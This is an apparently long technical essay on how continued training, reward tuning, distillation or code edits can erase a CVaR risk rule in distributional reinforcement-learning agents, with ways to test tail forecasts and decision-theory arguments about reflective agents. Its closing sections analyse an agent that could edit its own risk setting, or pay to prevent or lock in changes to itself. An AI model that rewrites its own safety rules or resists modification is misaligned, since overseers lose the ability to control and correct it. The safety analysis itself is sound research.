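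Forgetting is a related danger. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2016) finds that DQN agents periodically repeat mistakes, however bad, and attributes this to catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning overwrites old. An agent that has learned to avoid a disaster stops collecting examples of it, so its network may forget to predict it. DQN predicts only average returns, but a distributional critic trained on the same experience could lose the lower tail of its predictions in the same way, and the risk rule would then have no predicted disaster to avoid.

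### Experiments on continued training

Researchers have studied forgetting mainly in agents whose policy weights hold the safe behaviour. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots through a series of abrupt changes. One running robot had to stay below about 3.2 metres per second while it lost and regained its front or back leg every million steps. Existing methods generally failed to keep the robots within their safety limits while preserving what they had learned earlier.

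*SafeAdapt* (2026) likewise reports that agents can forget safe behaviour when they adapt to a new task without constraints. Elastic weight consolidation, which discourages changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, did not reliably prevent this. *SafeAdapt* instead computes a region of policy weights that is certified as safe for the original task and keeps later training inside it. So far this works only with finite sets of states and actions.

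An agent with a separate risk rule has less to forget, because its weights hold only the forecasts. But common practice does not always preserve those forecasts. Many robot learners train first on recorded data and then on live experience, which is called offline-to-online training. Li, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2026) that a critic trained on recordings can become misaligned as the policy and the data change. They therefore keep the pretrained actor and start live training with a new critic, after a short warm-up.

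Replacing the critic may be sensible for average performance, but it discards the part of the agent that a separate risk rule depends on. Each rare hazard must appear again in the new critic's training data before any setting of α can guard against it.

Other researchers have successfully moved distributional critics from recorded to live data. Dong and colleagues continued training with the same distributional loss and reached higher average success rates than earlier methods, with a 15% gain on one difficult puzzle task. *Unleashing Flow Policies with Distributional Critics* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also reports strong results after live fine-tuning, with an actor trained on the mean of the critic's distribution. Both results measure task performance, so they show that a distributional critic can keep learning usefully but not whether its lowest quantiles stay accurate.

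The boat tests by Zhang and colleagues are a reason not to assume so. Their risk-neutrally trained critic worked far better for the mean than for CVaR at 0.25, and the tests did not isolate the reasons.

### The missing test

No published experiment appears to have trained a cautious distributional agent further for average return and then measured its attitude to risk again. The nearest studies each lack part of this. Dhoot and colleagues measured the risk attitudes of language models after cautious training, but did not then train them for average return. *Cautious Reinforcement Learning via Distributional Risk in the Dual Domain* (2020) used the opposite order, with an agent that learned risk-neutrally on a 10 × 10 grid before becoming cautious. Alfarra and colleagues froze a distributional critic and updated the actor. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) describes the effect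 of later training on language models' risk attitudes as underexplored.

Researchers could easily test this directly in a small simulated world with known odds. They could train one critic, apply CVaR at 0.2, and give each of three copies a different one of the three kinds of further training. During that training, they would change some hazards without changing the average return. They would then compare each copy's low quantiles with the actual returns, both in states that a risk-neutral agent visits and in states that a cautious agent visits.

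They would also need to compare the agent's choices with those of an ideal agent that knows the true odds. Suppose further training has collapsed the forecast for the original risky action to its mean of 14. The agent now takes the gamble, which an ideal agent would take only if its α were above 0.375. The program's α would still be 0.2, so they would miss the change if they inspected only that setting.

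## How can further training or tuning cancel the risk rule?

The risk rule in the previous section was protected from training because it was fixed code and the critic had its own loss. A developer can lose that protection without editing the line that computes CVaR. In the running example, an agent that takes the risky action earns 14 on average instead of 4, so any procedure that adjusts part of the agent to raise its average reward will favour changes that make it take that action.

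### Reward gradients that reach the critic

If an agent always takes the action with the highest score, reward gradients have no way into the critic, because a tiny change in a score almost never changes the choice. They do have a way in if the agent picks actions at random, with probabilities that depend smoothly on the scores. The usual formula is the softmax:

π(a) = exp(q(a)/T) / Σ_b exp(q(b)/T)

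Here q(a) is the risk-adjusted score of action a, and the temperature T sets how random the choice is. The average return is J = Σ_b π(b) μ(b), where μ(b) is the true mean return of action b. Raising q(a) slightly increases π(a) at the rate π(a)(1 − π(a))/T and reduces each other probability π(b) at the rate π(a)π(b)/T. Adding up the effects on J gives

∂J/∂q(a) = π(a) (μ(a) − J) / T

Training on average return therefore raises the score of any action whose mean is above the policy's average, however bad its worst outcomes are.

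This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the formula. The critic stores five equally weighted quantiles for each action: −10, 20, 20, 20 and 20 for risky, and five 4s for safe. CVaR at 0.2 is the lowest quantile, so the scores are −10 for risky and 4 for safe. At T = 5, the agent takes risky with probability 1/(1 + e^2.8), or about 6%, and J is about 4.57. The gradient for risky's score is 0.0573 × (14 − 4.57)/5, or about 0.108.

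Training changes only the lowest quantile of each action, because the score depends only on that quantile. A gradient step of size 1 raises the risky action's lowest quantile from −10 to about −9.89 and leaves its other four unchanged. The same step lowers the safe action's lowest quantile from 4 to about 3.89. After 29 steps, the agent chooses the risky action 54% of the time. Its critic predicts that the worst fifth of returns is −2.6 for the risky action and −3.4 for the safe one, although the safe action always returns 4. The program still uses α = 0.2, but training has made the one quantile per action that the rule uses inaccurate.

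Keeping the quantile loss switched on may not be enough to prevent this. For each of the two lowest quantiles, that loss pulls the estimate back towards the truth by 0.1 per unit step on average, however far it has drifted. If the developer gives both objectives equal weight and updates both actions at every step, the reward gradient starts at 0.108, slightly stronger than that pull. It then grows as the agent takes risky more often, up to a maximum of 0.5. The two balance only when the agent takes risky about 95% of the time. At that point the lowest quantiles are about 4.2 for risky and −10.2 for safe, so the two forecasts have almost swapped. If the reward objective had half that weight, the quantile loss would be stronger from the start and the forecasts would stay correct.

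A developer can detect the damage by forcing the agent to take each action many times and comparing the worst fifth of actual returns with the forecast for that tail. Checking the forecasts of the average return is much less sensitive. After the 29 steps without a quantile loss, those forecasts are wrong by only 1.5, while the tail forecasts are wrong by 7.4.

### A separate actor under a neutral objective

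A separate actor's caution is stored in its own weights, so training the actor on average return can remove that caution even if the critic stays accurate.

This can happen quickly. Suppose a single weight sets the log-odds of taking the risky action, and the actor starts with a 5% probability p of taking it. The gradient of average return with respect to that weight is 10p(1 − p), which is 0.475 at first. With a step size of 0.1, the actor reaches even odds after about 26 updates. Real networks have many more weights and noisier gradients, but training pushes them in the same direction.

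A developer who has kept a distributional critic can test, with little computation, whether the actor still follows the risk rule. The program can compute the CVaR of the actor's chosen action and of some alternatives, then record how often the actor passes over an action with a clearly higher CVaR. A rise in that rate during further training would suggest that the actor is departing from the rule. Because the test depends on the critic's forecasts, the critic's accuracy in the tail needs a separate check.

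An actor that takes the risk level as an input may stop responding to it, so it needs another test. In the tests by Choi and colleagues described earlier, lowering α from 0.75 to 0.25 more than halved collisions when sensor readings were sparse. But the algorithm had drawn new risk levels for old experience when training that agent. When it reused the stored levels instead, average collisions were 0.39, 0.38 and 0.37 at α = 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, so α hardly mattered in that range. A developer could repeat this sweep after further training to see whether lowering α still makes the robot more careful.

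### Choosing the risk level by score

Developers routinely try several values of a setting and keep the one that scores best. If they tune α this way, they may choose 1, which removes the caution. In Zhang and colleagues' boat tests with an ordinary IQN critic, raising α increased the average reward at all three levels of difficulty. On the hardest course, the reward was −93 at α = 0.25, −7 at 0.5, 40 at 0.75 and 48 at 1. Removing the caution would have done no harm there, since the boat also reached its goal most often at α = 1.

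In *Risk-Sensitive Mission Planning for Multi-Target On-Orbit Inspection via Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Abdin (2026) trained a simulated spacecraft to choose which of five satellites to inspect within a limited time. Some inspections could fail and bring a large loss, but their reward on success was large enough to give them the higher average value. The agent scored each option by its mean return minus λ times its variance. In the running example, risky would score 14 − 144λ, so an agent with λ above about 0.07 would choose safe. In Abdin's tests, risk-averse agents roughly halved the variance of the return and had a lower probability of a mission loss, but their mean return was also lower. The same search for the highest mean return would therefore push λ towards 0 and remove this protection.

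Gradient descent can make the same change if α is a trainable number. As α rises above 0.2, risky's CVaR is 20 − 6/α, which initially grows at a rate of 150 per unit of α. Multiplying this rate by the earlier gradient of 0.108 gives a gradient of about 16 with respect to α. A single step of size 0.01 would raise α from 0.2 to about 0.36 and the probability of taking risky from 6% to 47%.

Other settings can weaken the rule while α stays fixed. Raising the softmax temperature from 5 to 50 makes the agent choose the risky action 43% of the time, even when its forecasts are correct. Tuning the temperature for reward can therefore make the agent less cautious even if the developer locks α.

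### What do adaptive methods adapt?

Some algorithms choose a degree of caution automatically during training. Moskovitz, Parker-Holder and colleagues (2021), in *Tactical Optimism and Pessimism for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use a multi-armed bandit, an algorithm that repeatedly picks among several options and shifts towards those that pay well. At the start of each episode, their method (TOP) draws a setting β, which is either −1 or 0. At the end, it updates the weight of the chosen setting:

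w(β) ← w(β) + η × f / p(β)

Here f is the change in total reward since the previous episode, p(β) is the algorithm's probability of choosing that setting, and η is a step size. The algorithm is more likely to choose settings with larger weights.

In the running example, if the options were α = 0.2 and α = 1, this update would remove the caution. They earn 4 and 14 on average, respectively, so the weight of α = 1 would gain 10η relative to the weight of α = 0.2 in an average episode.

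But TOP's β controls how pessimistic the method is about errors in its two distributional critics, not its attitude to environmental risk. At each quantile level, TOP averages the critics' estimates and adds β times a measure of their disagreement, then trains the actor on the plain average of the resulting quantiles. If both critics correctly predict −10 and 20 for the risky action, they do not disagree, and the action scores 14 under either setting of β. As TOP tuned β over time, it became more pessimistic on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and more optimistic on a simulated humanoid.

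*DRL-ORA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes this line of work as choosing between distortion functions, which would make it a search over risk rules. That description does not fit TOP's formula, though Moskovitz and colleagues suggest learning a weighting over quantiles as future work. Learning such a weighting from the same reward feedback could remove an agent's caution about real hazards.

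Wu and colleagues' own method applies CVaR to the disagreement among several critics' average forecasts and is neutral towards randomness in the returns. *Automatic Risk Adaptation in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Schubert, Rosenhahn and colleagues, 2021) presents ARA, which applies CVaR to the return distribution but sets α by how unfamiliar the current state is. The table compares these methods with ART-IQN, the drone controller mentioned earlier.

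| Method | What it adjusts | Signal it follows |
|---|---|---|
| TOP | Weight on disagreement between two critics | Change in episode reward |
| DRL-ORA | CVaR level for disagreement among several critics | Change in the risk score as the critics learn |
| ART-IQN | CVaR level for the return distribution | Change in the spread of predicted low returns |
| ARA | CVaR level for the return distribution | Unfamiliarity of the state |

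TOP makes its adjustments based on reward but does not change the agent's attitude to environmental risk, while ART-IQN and ARA change that attitude but not based on reward. So none of the four is a direct example of a bandit tuning away caution about environmental risk. Reward feedback can also be a poor guide to performance. *Learning Pessimism for Robust and Efficient Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that a bandit of this kind failed to find the moderate pessimism that helped on two walking tasks, apparently because short-term gains in reward did not reflect how well the agent was learning overall.

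ARA could also lose caution as a state becomes familiar. It sets α = e^(−u), where u is a network's prediction error divided by the running average of that error. The network predicts familiar states well and unfamiliar ones badly. In the running example, the agent takes the risky action once u falls below about 0.98, even though the action still fails one time in five. This may be reasonable when most failures come from inexperience, but not when the hazard is real and permanent.

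A developer can detect changes in the risk level by logging α, or the equivalent setting, over time, along with the signal that changed it. The final value alone would not show whether the program had temporarily become less risk-averse in a dangerous state.

### When caution also raises the score

Tuning for reward does not always remove caution. Cautious rules raised average scores on some Atari games. Stachowicz and Levine found that training a simulated off-road car on roughly the worst 10% of returns made it faster than risk-neutral training did, with far fewer failures, so a developer who cared only about speed would have kept that setting. With a simulated running robot, their method averaged 11 failures during training and a final speed of 9.61, compared with 152 failures and 7.67 for SAC.

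In these tasks a failure ends the attempt, so avoiding failures also protects future reward. Caution probably also makes returns easier for the critic to estimate, but this benefit may matter less once an agent has learned the task. A developer who resumes tuning at that point could find that a less cautious setting now scores better, though the car experiments did not test this.

Even when tuning keeps some caution, it may not keep the safest amount. Choi and colleagues also trained their robot with the power rule, where more negative settings are more cautious. With a narrow field of view, a setting of −1 earned the highest reward of any agent in the comparison (515), with 0.58 collisions per episode. A setting of −1.5 earned slightly less (512) but had fewer collisions (0.48).

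The best-scoring level also depends on the task. Schubert and colleagues trained two simulated robots while varying their weight and the friction under their feet. For the four-legged Ant, a fixed α of 0.25 slightly beat neutral training, while 0.75 did badly. For Hopper, 0.75 was the best fixed level and 0.25 fell short. Tuning the same agent may therefore keep its caution on one task and remove it on another.

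### Copying the agent or deleting the rule

Developers often make a smaller or faster version of an agent by distillation, in which a new network learns to reproduce the original's outputs. If those outputs are actions, the new network can learn to choose the safe action without learning the return distribution, the value of α or the comparison between them.

The copy may behave identically to the original agent until the odds change. If risky's failure rate falls to 0.05 and the original critic learns this, the original agent switches to risky, while the copy keeps choosing safe. The copy could also keep choosing a familiar action after it became dangerous. A cautious agent also rarely visits the states that follow a gamble, so the training data would contain few examples of how to behave there.

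Further training on average reward can then change the copy's preference directly, as it can for any actor. Copying the critic's full distributions and reattaching the rule would preserve more, but copying only its average forecasts would not be enough, because the rule needs the spread of possible returns.

To detect a copy that has learned only the original agent's habits, a developer can change the odds in a test where the original responds correctly to the change, give both agents the same new information, and check whether the copy's choices change too. Testing only on the situations used for copying would miss the problem.

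Deleting the rule is even easier. A developer can replace CVaR with the mean in one line or set α to 1. An agent able to edit its own code could do the same. If a robot has an adjustable risk level, its user can switch it to risk-neutral behaviour at any time.

The change can also be accidental. Stachowicz and Levine define α in the opposite direction, so that 0 is neutral and 0.9 means the worst 10% of returns. Someone who copied their 0.9 into a program with the usual convention would average over the worst 90%, so Risky would score about 13.3 and the agent would take it. Comparing the deployed code and settings with an approved version would catch a deliberate deletion, but not a mistake already in the approved version. A test gamble with a known correct choice would catch both.

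### Protecting the critic and the setting

The simplest way to keep training from falsifying the critic's forecasts is to stop reward gradients at the critic. The program treats the critic's outputs as fixed numbers when it computes the gradient of average return, so only the critic's own loss can change its weights. Stachowicz and Levine use a similar separation. They train the actor by differentiating through CVaR, but that gradient updates only the actor's weights, and the critics learn from a separate loss.

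This separation works fully only if the networks share no weights. If an actor and a critic share the layers that process camera images, reward gradients for the actor can change those layers and shift the critic's forecasts. To prevent this, the developer would have to block the gradients before they reach the shared layers, or use separate networks.

*Risk-Aware Generative Inpainting for Optimized Design Editing of EV Battery Cooling Channels* (2026) trains its value function by supervised regression, with the risk level as an input, and never updates it in a reinforcement learning loop. The resulting design tool uses the risk level only when selecting a design. An agent that must learn the long-run effects of its actions usually cannot avoid such a loop as easily, but it can still keep the reward objective out of the critic's training.

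Stopping gradients does not protect α, so the developer also has to keep it out of the search for better scores, along with the temperature and any other setting that can make the rule ineffective. α must then be chosen another way. Abdin proposes setting the risk-aversion weight from a required probability of mission loss, so the operator decides how much danger is acceptable before looking at the average return. Zhang and colleagues choose the strength of their worst-case rule on separate validation scenarios and then fix it. Whether this protects caution depends on what they measure in those scenarios, because validating by average reward would bring back the incentive to weaken the rule.

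Choosing a level by its failure rate is safer in principle, but it needs enough data. Schubert and colleagues tested one value function at different CVaR levels in a small world where wind could blow the agent into lava. In an unfamiliar east wind, the best level failed in 34% of episodes and the worst in 49%, which they present as evidence that the choice of level matters. But they ran only 100 episodes per level. With that few episodes, if ten policies all had a true failure rate of 44%, their highest and lowest measured rates would typically differ by about 15 percentage points, the same as the reported gap. A developer who picked the best level from this test might therefore be choosing one that did better only by chance.

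A fixed level can also become unsuitable when the agent moves to a new task. The developer can then openly choose a new one based on the same safety requirement, instead of letting a search for reward change it.

### Testing the predicted tail

No single check catches every change. The table shows what a developer would see in each case if nothing else had gone wrong.

| Change | α in the program | Predicted tail against actual returns | Choice between safe and risky |
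|---|---|---|---|
| Reward gradients reach the critic | Unchanged | Wrong | Moves towards risky |
| Neutral training rewrites the actor | Unchanged or absent | Can stay accurate | Moves towards risky |
| A search raises α | Higher | Accurate | Switches to risky above 0.375 |
| A search raises the temperature | Unchanged | Accurate | Becomes more random |
| A new network copies the actions | Absent | No prediction to test | Stays safe until further training |

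Testing the tail is the hardest of these checks. Prasad (2026), in *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?*, tested it by restarting simplified Atari games from saved states. Prasad forced the agent to take each of the critic's two highest-rated actions and then let it play on, repeating this 2,000 times per action to estimate the true return distribution.

The audit focused on states where the critic predicted a trade-off between risks. For each state, Prasad took the average gap between the two actions' quantiles and subtracted the gap between their means. The result is zero if one action is at least as good at every quantile level. For safe and risky, the average quantile gap is (14 + 4 × 16)/5 = 15.6 and the means differ by 10, so the result is 5.6. A positive result means a cautious agent and a neutral one could choose differently.

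In the 2% of states where the critics predicted the largest trade-offs, the audit refuted between 40% and 95% of the predictions, depending on the game and the type of critic. It confirmed none of the 735 predictions it tested from QR-DQN critics. In some Breakout states, the player had already lost the ball and all 2,000 continuations gave the same return, yet the critic predicted wide return distributions for both actions.

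Further training from 500,000 to 3 million steps raised the average Breakout score from 8.6 to 14.4, but the audit still refuted more than 80% of the top claims. Training with CVaR at 0.25 did not help either. A developer therefore needs to run the test both before and after further training, because a tail forecast that is bad afterwards may already have been bad before.

Acting on these forecasts sometimes made decisions worse. Prasad compared CVaR at 0.1 with the mean in states where one action was measurably safer. In Breakout, CVaR picked the safer action 81% of the time and the mean 44%. In Seaquest, CVaR picked it 34% of the time and the mean 63%. Prasad found no signal in the critic that a user could use to tell which case applied.

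These games seem to contain few real trade-offs of the kind the audit tests for, so the results leave open whether distributional critics can learn them. In a simple corridor where the agent repeatedly chose between a certain reward and a gamble with the same mean, the same audit confirmed 97% of the critic's predictions. The critic's CVaR identified the safer action at least 99% of the time. A developer could add gambles like these to a larger simulator so that the tail test has a known answer.

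Adjusting the critic until it passes a calibration test does not solve the problem. Prasad fitted a correction that shrank the critic's largest predictions to between 12% and 22% of their original size. The corrected critic passed more of the audit, but only because it no longer predicted any of the real trade-offs. A useful test must therefore check both that the critic still identifies known hazards and that it avoids false alarms.

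The test can fail in ways that are easy to miss. In Prasad's first version, copying a saved game also copied its random number generator, so every restart produced the same future. As a result, the audit wrongly classified all the predicted risk as false. Prasad noticed only because a game with random events had become perfectly predictable.

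## Would an agent that reflects on its risk rule keep it?

An agent that can predict its own choices may discover that its risk rule will later make it do something it currently wants to avoid. In Lim and Malik's two-step example, an agent using CVaR at 0.2 at first prefers a plan with a CVaR of 0.55, which takes the gamble if the second choice arises. When the agent gets there, the same rule makes it take the certain 0.05 instead, so the plan it carries out has a CVaR of only 0.05. Giving up a fixed amount of return lowers a plan's CVaR by that amount, so at the start the agent would give up as much as 0.5 to bind its later choice.

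Becoming risk-neutral would remove this conflict, since a risk-neutral agent also takes the gamble. But the agent judges any change to itself by the CVaR of the outcomes that would follow. If it is about to choose between the safe and risky actions in the running example, becoming risk-neutral would lower that CVaR from 4 to −10, so it would accept a loss of up to 14 to prevent the change. Reflection can lead an agent to repair or defend its caution as well as to abandon it.

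### The independence axiom

The conflict arises because CVaR violates independence, the axiom of expected utility theory that Yaari replaced. A prospect is a set of outcomes with their probabilities. Independence requires an agent that prefers prospect X to prospect Y to keep that preference when each is mixed with the same chance of a third prospect Z.

In the two-step example, X is a certain 0.05, Y is a gamble that pays 1 with probability 0.7, and Z is a reward of 1. X alone has a CVaR of 0.05 and Y alone has a CVaR of 0. If each is mixed with Z, so that the agent gets Z with probability 0.7 and the original option otherwise, Y's score rises to 0.55 while X's stays at 0.05, and the preference reverses. This happens because the weight CVaR gives an outcome depends on what else might happen. Expected utility cannot reverse in this way, because mixing scales both scores by the same factor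 and adds the same amount to each.

The same problem affects every distortion risk measure except the mean. Consider a gamble that pays 0 with probability u and 1 otherwise. A rule with weighting function w scores it at 1 − w(u), so the agent is indifferent between the gamble and that amount for certain. Under the expected utility axioms, it must stay indifferent when both options are mixed with the same third prospect. If the third prospect is a certain 1, this requires

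w(pu) = w(p) × w(u)

for all probabilities p and u. If the third prospect is a certain 0, the function g(q) = 1 − w(1 − q) must satisfy the same equation. Among continuous weighting functions, only powers satisfy either equation, and only w(u) = u satisfies both.

People violate the axiom too. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) describes someone who prefers $1 million for certain to an even chance of $3 million, but prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. Each option in the second pair gives a two-in-three chance of getting the corresponding option in the first pair, and otherwise nothing. Many people find preferences like these reasonable, so an axiom that forbids them needs an argument.

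### Paying for something free

Gustafsson's argument is that an agent with such preferences will pay for something it could have kept for free. Applied to the two-step example, it runs as follows:

1. The agent holds the plan with the gamble, worth 0.55.
2. A trader offers to lock in that plan for a fee of 0.1.
3. If the agent declines, and then reaches the second choice, the trader offers to swap the gamble for a certain 0.05.

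The agent predicts that it would accept the swap, so declining the lock-in leads to a plan worth 0.05. The locked-in plan is worth 0.45 after the fee, so the agent pays. But it could have had the same plan for free by declining both offers, which would have left it 0.1 better off however the gambles turned out.

To conclude that the preferences are irrational, the argument needs several premises:

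- The agent predicts its later choices by reasoning backwards from the end, and acts on those predictions.
- If it prefers one prospect to another, it would still prefer it after paying some small enough cost.
- What it is rational to choose depends only on what can still happen. Gustafsson calls this Decision-Tree Separability.
- A rational agent that knows the whole set-up does not pay for what it could keep for free.
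- The set-up is possible, and preferences that would get an otherwise rational agent exploited in a possible situation are irrational, even if that situation never arises.

These premises support only a weak version of independence, which rules out mixing that reverses a preference. Expected utility theory needs a stronger version, which also rules out mixing that turns a preference into indifference. To get the stronger version, Gustafsson also assumes a dominance principle, completeness (the agent can compare any two prospects) and transitivity. Separate money pumps support completeness and transitivity. The remaining axiom, continuity, has weaker support, because the trader in the argument for it must accept a tiny risk of having to give something up.

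Anyone defending an agent that ranks prospects by CVaR has to reject one of the premises in the list, because disputing these additions doesn't help. The agent gives every prospect a number, so its preferences are already complete and transitive, and they violate even the weak version of independence.

### Foresight and resolve

How well the agent does against the trader depends on how it treats its own later choices. Philosophers distinguish three approaches, and each resembles a design described earlier.

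| Approach | Similar design | Response to the trader | CVaR of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive: picks the best plan without asking whether it will follow it | Neutral training, rule added at deployment | Declines the lock-in, then accepts the swap | 0.05 |
| Sophisticated: predicts its later choice | Rule in the training target | Pays for the lock-in | 0.45 |
| Resolute: carries out its original plan | Running threshold | Declines both offers | 0.55 |

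A defender of sophisticated choice can say that the agent does as well as it can, because the free plan was never available to an agent that would not have carried it out. Gustafsson agrees that paying is rational given the agent's preferences, but blames those preferences for making the free plan unavailable.

The philosopher Edward McClennen defended resolute choice, in which an agent sticks to its plan even when it would otherwise choose differently. Mirzanejad and colleagues build the same commitment into their planning objective. Gustafsson objects that resolute choice stops looking plausible once someone spells out how it works. He argues that if the agent follows the plan against its current preferences, it acts irrationally, since those preferences should already include everything it cares about. If adopting the plan makes deviation impossible, the agent has an option that wasn't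 in the original problem, and a trader could charge for it. If the agent changes its preferences to fit the plan, it concedes that the old ones were defective, which is what money-pump arguments aim to show.

These objections matter less in practice for software than for people. A program can store a threshold and follow it later, and its designer may not mind admitting that the original rule needed repair. Once the starting threshold s is fixed, minimising the expected shortfall is the same as maximising the average of min(Z, s), where Z is the total return. That average is an expected utility, with a concave utility function that rises up to s and is flat above it. With s = 1, the agent takes the gamble and satisfies independence, and the trader cannot exploit it.

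So an agent can be consistent without being risk-neutral. It can keep a fixed threshold or adopt some other concave utility, as long as it always applies that utility to its total return. If it instead recomputed the threshold by applying CVaR afresh at the second choice, s would fall from 1 to 0.05 and the conflict would return.

Taking past rewards into account does not make the agent irrational either. Gustafsson discusses Mark Machina's example of a mother who flips a coin to decide which of two children gets a treat, and then wants to honour the result although she was indifferent between the children beforehand. Gustafsson answers that a treat given fairly is a different outcome from one given unfairly. Similarly, reward already earned is part of the outcome for an agent that cares about its total. The threshold of 1 is harder to justify on this view, because it depends on the 70% of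 runs that ended at the first step, which can no longer happen.

### Buchak's defence of risk-weighted utility

Lara Buchak rejects the conclusion that only expected utility maximisers are rational. In her risk-weighted expected utility theory, an agent has a utility for each outcome, a probability for each event and a separate attitude to risk, given by a function r. The agent scores a gamble by taking the utility of the worst outcome and adding, for each better outcome, the gain in utility over the next-worse one multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. With r(p) = p² and utility equal to money, this is the power rule at η = −1, which gives the average of the worse result from two independent tries at the gamble.

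In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak replies to two critics, one of whom is Rachael Briggs. Briggs argues that sophisticated choice cannot vindicate agents who follow Buchak's theory over time, contrary to Buchak's claim that both sophisticated and resolute choice do. Briggs also points out that parts of a plan have no stable value under the theory, which makes decisions harder to simplify. Step-by-step CVaR had a similar problem, because the value of the second choice depended on what else could have happened.

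Richard Pettigrew objects that risk-weighted values are poor estimates. Suppose one bet pays 100 on heads and another pays 100 on tails. An expected utility maximiser values each at 50, while Buchak's agent values each at 25. Whichever way the coin lands, the squared errors total 5,000 for the first agent and 6,250 for the second. Buchak answers that having worse estimates does not mean choosing a worse action. This reply is easier to accept if the agent has a separate critic, which can correctly forecast a mean of 50 while the agent uses 25 only to rank its options.

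### The long-run argument

Resolute choice protects a risk-weighted agent from the trader but exposes it to another argument. *Risk Aversion and the Long Run* (Thoma, 2019) begins with a story from the economist Paul Samuelson about a colleague who refused an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. The colleague said he would accept a hundred such bets, because the chance of losing overall is below 0.5%.

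The table shows the value of one bet and of a hundred independent bets under three rules. The figures for Buchak's rule are from Thoma, and those for exponential utility follow from its formula.

| Rule | One bet | A hundred bets |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | $50 | $5,000 |
| Buchak's rule with r(p) = p² | −$25 | $4,005 |
| Exponential utility, λ = 0.01 | −$36 | −$3,554 |

An agent following Buchak's rule makes the same choices as the colleague, and it accepts any series of three or more bets. But if the agent expects to face many such bets over a lifetime, and chooses resolutely among plans for all of them, it will take every one. Thoma concludes that the theory then recommends nearly the same choices as expected utility theory. An agent that considers each bet alone can stay cautious, but its caution depends on how it divides up its decisions, so the theory no longer describes a steady attitude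 to risk.

The same difficulty arises with CVaR. Ten risky actions in a row have a higher static CVaR than ten safe ones, so an agent that reflected on all ten choices together would take the risky action each time. Many-copies arguments extend this reasoning to identical agents that each face one gamble and care about their combined total.

Both arguments depend on the gambles being independent and survivable. If ten copies shared a flaw that made them all fail together, the CVaR of their combined return would be −100, and they would choose the safe action. Averaging also doesn't help an agent whose first loss is fatal. The long-run argument therefore weakens the case for caution about small, repeated gambles much more than the case for caution about a single catastrophe.

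### The case for exponential utility

Thornley and MacAskill, in their 2026 report for Forethought, argue that exponential utility, which they call constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), would survive this kind of reflection. It is an expected utility, so it satisfies independence and avoids the usual money pumps. It also withstands the long-run and many-copies arguments, for a reason that takes one line to show. For n independent copies of a gamble X,

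average of exp(−λ × total) = (average of exp(−λX))ⁿ

The certainty equivalent of n gambles is therefore n times that of one, so an agent that refuses one gamble also refuses ten. At λ = 0.2, one risky action is worth about −2 and ten are worth about −20, compared with 40 for ten safe actions.

A result in reinforcement learning leads to the same family of rules. *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (Marthe, Garivier and Vernade, 2023) examines which scores an agent can maximise exactly by dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last step and picks the best action in each state. For tasks with a fixed end and no discounting, the paper proves that a score must have two properties to be maximised this way, even if the method keeps the full return distribution.

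The first property is independence. When an action can lead to several next states, the best choice in one of them must not depend on what would have happened in the others. The second is translation, which means that adding the same amount to every return must not reverse a preference. Otherwise, the best action would depend on the reward already collected.

A continuous score that satisfies independence must rank gambles by the expected value of some utility function u. Translation also requires u(x + c) to rank gambles exactly as u(x) does, so u(x + c) must equal a × u(x) + b, where a and b depend only on c. The only increasing utility functions that satisfy this equation are linear and exponential. The mean and exponential utility are therefore the only continuous scores that pass, apart from rescaled versions that rank gambles identically.

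| Rule | Independence | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Yes | Yes |
| Exponential utility | Yes | Yes |
| Shortfall below a fixed threshold | Yes | No |
| CVaR, Wang and power rules | No | Yes |

The two literatures agree in part because their arguments rely on much the same mathematics. Thornley and MacAskill recommend CARA partly because an agent's wealth does not affect its choices under CARA, which is the translation property in another form. Doubts about the axioms therefore count against both arguments.

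### Objections to exponential utility

Exponential utility is consistent, but it can still lead to unreasonable choices. In the table above, a hundred of Samuelson's bets have a value of −$3,554 under exponential utility, although they almost certainly make money. At λ = 0.01, the agent refuses every even-odds bet that could lose $70 or more, however large the prize. Armendt writes in *On Risk and Rationality* (2014) that a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin strongly suggests that concave utility cannot fully explain plausible levels of risk aversion. This criticism applies especially to exponential utility because an agent that uses it never becomes less cautious as it gets richer.

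Thornley and MacAskill concede that such preferences seem unwise. One of their example agents prefers a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the whole universe. They claim only that it is hard to see what would make a reflective agent abandon these preferences. But an agent might reconsider what it wants money for. If its final goal were to build as many of something as possible, and each dollar bought the same number, caution about dollars would conflict with that goal, even if the agent's preferences passed the consistency tests.

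The tests also do not favour caution, since the mean and the risk-seeking version of exponential utility both pass them. They give a cautious exponential agent no reason to change, but they would not make a risk-neutral agent cautious.

Marthe and colleagues also note that with discounting, exponential utility loses the translation-like property it depends on, so λ has to shrink at every step. If γ = 0.99 and λ starts at 0.2, the agent refuses the risky action at first but takes it after about 66 steps, because λ has fallen to 0.103 by then. The switch is consistent with the agent's original plan but would surprise a user who expected constant caution.

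The theorem also does not cover agents that keep a running total of their rewards, such as the one Pires and colleagues built, though Marthe and colleagues point out that tracking the total takes much more computation. And the theorem applies only to choosing a plan. A distributional critic can still estimate the CVaR of a fixed plan, with an error that grows at most with the square of the number of steps.

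A designer who wants both stability and separation faces a trade-off. Exponential utility can be learned as one number per action, without a distributional critic, but the learned values then include the caution. A full distributional critic preserves the forecasts, but they still depend on λ through the training target.

### A rule the agent can find

Keeping the risk rule separate makes it easier to act on any of these arguments. Designers can read a one-line risk rule and check its setting, but an agent with access to its own code can find it just as easily. In the two-step example, the agent would accept a loss of up to 0.5 for a change that takes one edit.

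The edit might also go too far by setting α to 1, which makes the agent risk-neutral. This leads to the same plan as installing a running threshold, with the same score of 0.55, and it is simpler. An agent that considered only this decision would have no reason to prefer the threshold. It would notice the drawback of risk neutrality only if it also considered choices like the one between safe and risky.

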